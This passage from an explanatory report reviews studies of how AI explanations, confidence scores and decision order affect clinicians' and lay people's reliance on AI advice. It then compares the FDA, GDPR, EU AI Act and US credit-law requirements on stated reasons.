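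The step-by-step group was still more accurate after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right. But in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the format had no significant effect on accuracy, which was 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. The model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a radiologist who copied the step-by-step diagnosis every time would have beaten the group's average.

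### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared readers with very different levels of knowledge. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The system was right on ten of the 12. All participants saw its prediction, and some also saw highlighted regions of the image, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The written explanations had the largest effects, both when the system was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanations, compared with 8.6 with only the prediction and its confidence score. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanations, compared with 14.6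 with only the prediction and score.

Written explanations still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the basic prediction, because only two of the 12 predictions were wrong. If the effects stayed the same, this advantage would disappear once the system's accuracy fell below about 58%.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay participants were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the prediction. One explanation described a harmless mole as having mismatched halves, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. Someone without medical training would find it hard to tell whether the difference was large enough to matter. But in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's average confidence was 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 with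 or without explanations.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The basic prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy.

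Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers can treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the doctors were right about one time in nine, so they had few correct answers for bad advice to change. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some support, because more of the students were "deferential". However, the researchers applied that label to anyone who never gave a right answer when the system was wrong, which would include a student who ignored the advice and didn't know the disease.

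The written explanations helped the doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between the doctors' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without any advice.

### When the explanation shows the fault

An explanation could also protect people by revealing that a model relies on something irrelevant. A 2023 experiment in *JAMA* tested this. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half saw explanations alongside the model's decisions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

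Some of those explanations showed what was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes highlights that pointed to low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. But a highlighted area doesn't show what the model detected there or why it matters, so the clinicians had to recognise the warning themselves. Similarly, a rationale on the surgical ward that cited the lactate order would protect the doctor from error only if she realised that an order is not a test result.

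Highlighting the areas of an image that influenced a model's prediction may add little, even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw the highlights, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

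Other results are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people performed better when the model's recommendations came with explanations, in studies covering manufacturing, medicine and non-experts. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Its clearest findings were that clinicians who trusted AI accepted more of its recommendations, and that wrong recommendations substantially reduced clinicians' performance.

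### What people trust

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance is acting on that party's advice. People can rely on a system they have doubts about, and they can trust one that often misleads them.

Explanations tend to raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their trust at 4.01 out of 5 with explanations and 3.76 without. Software engineers in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) rated theirs at 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or none. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports a similar effect among 116 clinicians.

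These ratings don't show whether anyone made better decisions, and more trust can do harm. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explaining how AI had reached a decision made people more trusting of unfavourable court rulings and less inclined to appeal, which is bad for anyone whose ruling was wrong.

A system's stated accuracy may have little influence on trust. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 invented scenarios. Familiarity with the interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) had the largest effects on trust. Explainability had an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. Each effect depends on how much the scenarios varied that feature, since a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy should matter less than one between 60%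 and 95%. The participants also rated descriptions of systems without using one.

Professionals put accuracy first when researchers ask them what matters. Health workers interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* described it as a core condition for trust, and finance professionals in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites. Professionals may assume that any system their employer has approved is accurate enough, and then judge it by what they can see. People also don't always know what influences their judgements, so we can't tell from interviews alone how much accuracy matters to them in practice.

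Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and showed them alerts about patients who were getting worse, with reasons from two explanation methods. In one scenario, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's reasons did. The clinicians were not very worried by such conflicts as long as the alert was accurate.

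But the researchers had chosen only accurate alerts. A doctor who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether it is accurate, and conflicting reasons might be a useful sign that it isn't. The interviews also suggest that some clinicians judge explanations mainly by whether they agree with them. One doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one method's reasons because "it fits with my ground truth". A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations most, but in the dermatology experiments, the people with the least knowledge were the most easily misled.

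Clinicians may care more about what to do with a model's output than about technical transparency, as they did in the Dutch interviews that Mingels (2026) reanalysed.

### Alternatives to a rationale

A system can show people how reliable it is instead of giving reasons. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 US adults predicted whether other people earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups of participants saw predictions from a model that was right in 80% of the 40 cases. One of these four groups also saw how accurate the model was for people similar to the person in each case. A second model identified similar people by grouping them according to where the first model tended to make mistakes.

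| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice. They also did slightly better than the model alone, which suggests the extra figure helped them decide when to overrule the model.

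The figure could also mislead participants. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that it was high for four of the model's eight errors and low for the other four. When it was high, showing a confidence score nearly tripled the odds that participants followed the wrong advice, compared with showing only the prediction, and showing the accuracy on similar cases almost doubled them. When the figure was low, showing it reduced the odds by about 40% to 45%.

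*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment in recommending that medical systems show doctors how accurate the system was on similar past cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when a system is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that second claim. Participants who saw past performance followed overconfident errors more often than those who saw only the prediction, and their advantage over those who saw a plain confidence score was not statistically significant. The participants were also lay people who learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors seldom do. Showing past performance is still worth testing on a ward, where a system's low accuracy for recent surgical patients might lead a doctor to check an alert more carefully.

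In a study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers warned of a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026 they dropped that phrase and reported that the differences among their four forms of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The result is suggestive but too weak to justify replacing explanations with probabilities.

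People can also make their own decision before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants do this and showed others the system's prediction from the start. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came later.

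These findings are compatible if people who have already decided are harder to influence. Deciding first would then protect them from wrong advice but also make them benefit less from right advice, so it would make the most sense where the system is often wrong or its errors are dangerous. A radiologist can easily decide first by reading a scan before opening the model's diagnosis, but the doctor on the surgical ward may be looking at the patient only because of the alert. The system could at least show her the readings and the wound note before the 78%.

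Deciding before seeing the system's recommendation may also show people when they need an explanation. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, mostly wanted one when a prediction differed from their own judgement. Showing a rationale only then could save doctors time, but they wouldn't get one when they and the system make the same mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

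### Do explanations help only when people can check the advice?

The results for lay participants in the dermatology study fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help with single decisions only by making advice easier to verify. The participants couldn't judge the signs of melanoma described in the model's written explanations, which drew them towards its answer whether that answer was right or wrong.

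The *JAMA* experiment shows that being able to check an explanation isn't enough. Clinicians know that bone density doesn't explain respiratory failure, but seeing it highlighted didn't restore their accuracy. People can also check advice without an explanation. The radiologists who saw a single diagnosis could compare it with the scan, which may be why they rejected wrong advice as often as those who saw the reasoning. None of these experiments compared easily checked and hard-to-check versions of the same explanation, so the claim hasn't been tested directly.

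Explanations can also change decisions by showing that a prediction rests on grounds people reject, even when they don't show that it is wrong. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received a model's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode its profit-maximising recommendation. Whether their decisions were better depends on how much fair treatment should count against profit. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants still looked at the predictions but avoided the explanations.

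Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only to the extent that they help people verify a model's prediction is therefore too strong. On the ward, a rationale that included the lactate order would not verify anything about the patient, but it would give the doctor a good reason to put less weight on the 78%.

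## What does the law require of a stated reason?

Knowing about the lactate order would have helped the doctor on the surgical ward judge the alert, but whether anyone has to tell her depends on the law. Some laws on stated reasons concern the professional who uses a system, and others protect the person affected by the decision. They also set different standards for an adequate reason.

### Clinical software that doctors can review

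The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as medical devices, and may require clearance or approval before a company can sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains the four criteria for the exemption:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
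2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports clinicians with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It is intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and why they matter. They should describe in plain language how the software arrives at recommendations, what data they used to build it and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should display the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient,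 for example which facts matched which criteria in a guideline. Developers should put the most important information first so that clinicians aren't overloaded. These recommendations also apply to proprietary software.

In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a patient's record and her latest mammogram report to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The software still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which items in the record it considers, don't know enough about the training and test data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and can't see the key variables that influenced the recommendation. Software in another example ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify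 the studies that best match the patient.

The point about key variables comes close to requiring faithfulness. A rationale that cited the fever and the wound but not the lactate order would leave out the most important variable. But the FDA doesn't recommend any test of whether the variables a system names are the ones that influenced it. It says developers may sometimes need usability testing, which could show whether clinicians understand the information but not whether it is accurate. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to allow, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation in practice, or that they catch more errors when they do.

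### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Giving a rationale could not exempt the alert on the ward from regulation as a device. The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, because a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the system didn't prompt them. The FDA states that this bias gets worse in urgent situations, when people can't properly consider other information.

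That is a sensible reason to regulate urgent alerts more strictly. But the experiments on reliance suggest that clinicians can follow wrong advice even when the explanation shows a fault, so lack of time isn't the only problem.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion, and the version issued on 6 January 2026 moved it to the fourth. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move made no practical difference, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Some of the old wording seemed to remain under the third criterion, according to an article in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted the leftover references and reissued the guidance on 29 January. Its examples give some idea of what counts as time-critical. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack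 or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee, but the agency is more lenient about software that predicts such events without that 24-hour window.

This leniency is the main change in the new guidance. Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the program also analysed laboratory signals to diagnose the infection, the FDA would still regulate it.

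The change is reasonable, because developers used to have an incentive to add alternatives to a recommendation just to stay exempt. But it is hard to decide when only one option is appropriate. The Berlin surgeons rarely all chose the same treatment for a dislocated shoulder, and a developer who had consulted just one of them might have thought only one treatment was appropriate.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

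The European Union's leading judgment on explaining automated decisions began with a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, says an Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), from Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, reports that her credit score was in fact good, so she had particular reason to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

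The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given a customer neither this information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The customer then got into a dispute with Vienna's city administration over enforcing that ruling, and the court hearing the dispute asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

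On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a general description of credit scoring nor a plausible reason made up afterwards would therefore be enough. The explanation must also be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

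Handing over the algorithm fails this second requirement because few customers could use a complete formula to find a mistake, even though it would accurately show how the company calculated a score. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer scores badly because the company's records show that she moved house three times in two years. The company could tell her this and add that she would have passed with one move. If she has moved only once, she would then know to challenge the record of her moves.

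In Dun & Bradstreet's case, the Court also ruled that a company can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies to make them aware of it.

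This right applies to automated decisions, so it may not help a loan applicant if an officer considered a system's advice but decided independently, which is how decision-support systems are supposed to work.

### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

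Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation for the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Medical devices generally come under a different annex, so a hospital patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so a person with a claim to an explanation under the GDPR would use that instead.

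Article 86 seems to require less detail about the model than the Court of Justice did. A bank might answer that a credit score was one of three things the loan officer considered, and that the officer refused the loan mainly because of low income and missed payments. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the bank to explain how the model calculated the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which would often require more than the bank's answer. The officer may also be wrong about why they refused the loan, as doctors can be about their reasons for prescribing.

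In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, giving companies more time to comply. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither changes nor postpones it. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

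In practice, though, Article 86 may apply to almost nothing yet. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. The amended Article 111 also largely exempts systems already on the market before the delayed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exemption covers every high-risk system in use today. A bank that keeps its current credit model unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might interpret it differently.

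### Refused credit in the United States

US law on refused credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that telling applicants they didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders can't omit a factor that was a principal reason.

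A lender has to disclose a principal reason for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear to the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The disclosure requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their credit. To correct an error, it may be enough to know which entry to check.

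In the 2022 circular, the Bureau said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A note added that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to rely on the reasons in the Bureau's sample forms when those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused someone.

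The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) quotes the acting director as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders with complex models still have to give specific and accurate reasons. However, they no longer have the Bureau's explanation of how that requirement applies to such models, including its note on validation.

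More than one set of reasons can be accurate. Even with a point score, the main reason for a decision can depend on whether the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum or the average.

A lender that let a language model decide loan applications and write the notices would find it harder to check the stated reasons. If a notice cited the applicant's debt ratio, as in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the lender could confirm the ratio from the application but still not know whether the ratio was a principal reason for the refusal.

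### Do any of these laws require a test?

The table shows whether each rule mainly requires faithfulness, intelligibility to the person who receives the reasons, or reviewability, meaning that a professional can check the basis for a recommendation.

| Rule | Who receives the reasons | Main standard | Required test of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Clinicians | Reviewability | None, though some developers may need usability testing |
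| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | People affected by automated decisions | Faithfulness and intelligibility | None specified |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Intelligibility | None specified |
| US credit law | Refused applicants | Faithfulness about the principal factors | None specified, but the reasons must be accurate |

None of these rules requires a test of faithfulness, such as deleting a stated reason and running the model again. Still, a company that must give accurate reasons needs some way to check them. With a point score it can look up the points, but with an opaque model it will probably have to run altered cases. The Court of Justice's suggestion comes closest to building such a test into the explanation, because a company can't reliably tell a customer that the result would have been different with one house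 move unless it has calculated the result for one move.

The rules don't require a match with expert reasoning either. The FDA comes closest by expecting clinical software to use information from "well-understood and accepted sources". For example, software that predicts heart disease loses the FDA's leniency if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. But this condition covers only the software's inputs and sources, so software could meet it and still combine them in a way that no doctor would.

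Requiring stated reasons to match those of experts could also conflict with requiring them to be accurate. A loan officer might find a short credit history a more sensible reason for refusing a loan than the age of a car. But if the car's age was the principal reason, a lender that gave the credit history instead would break the law.
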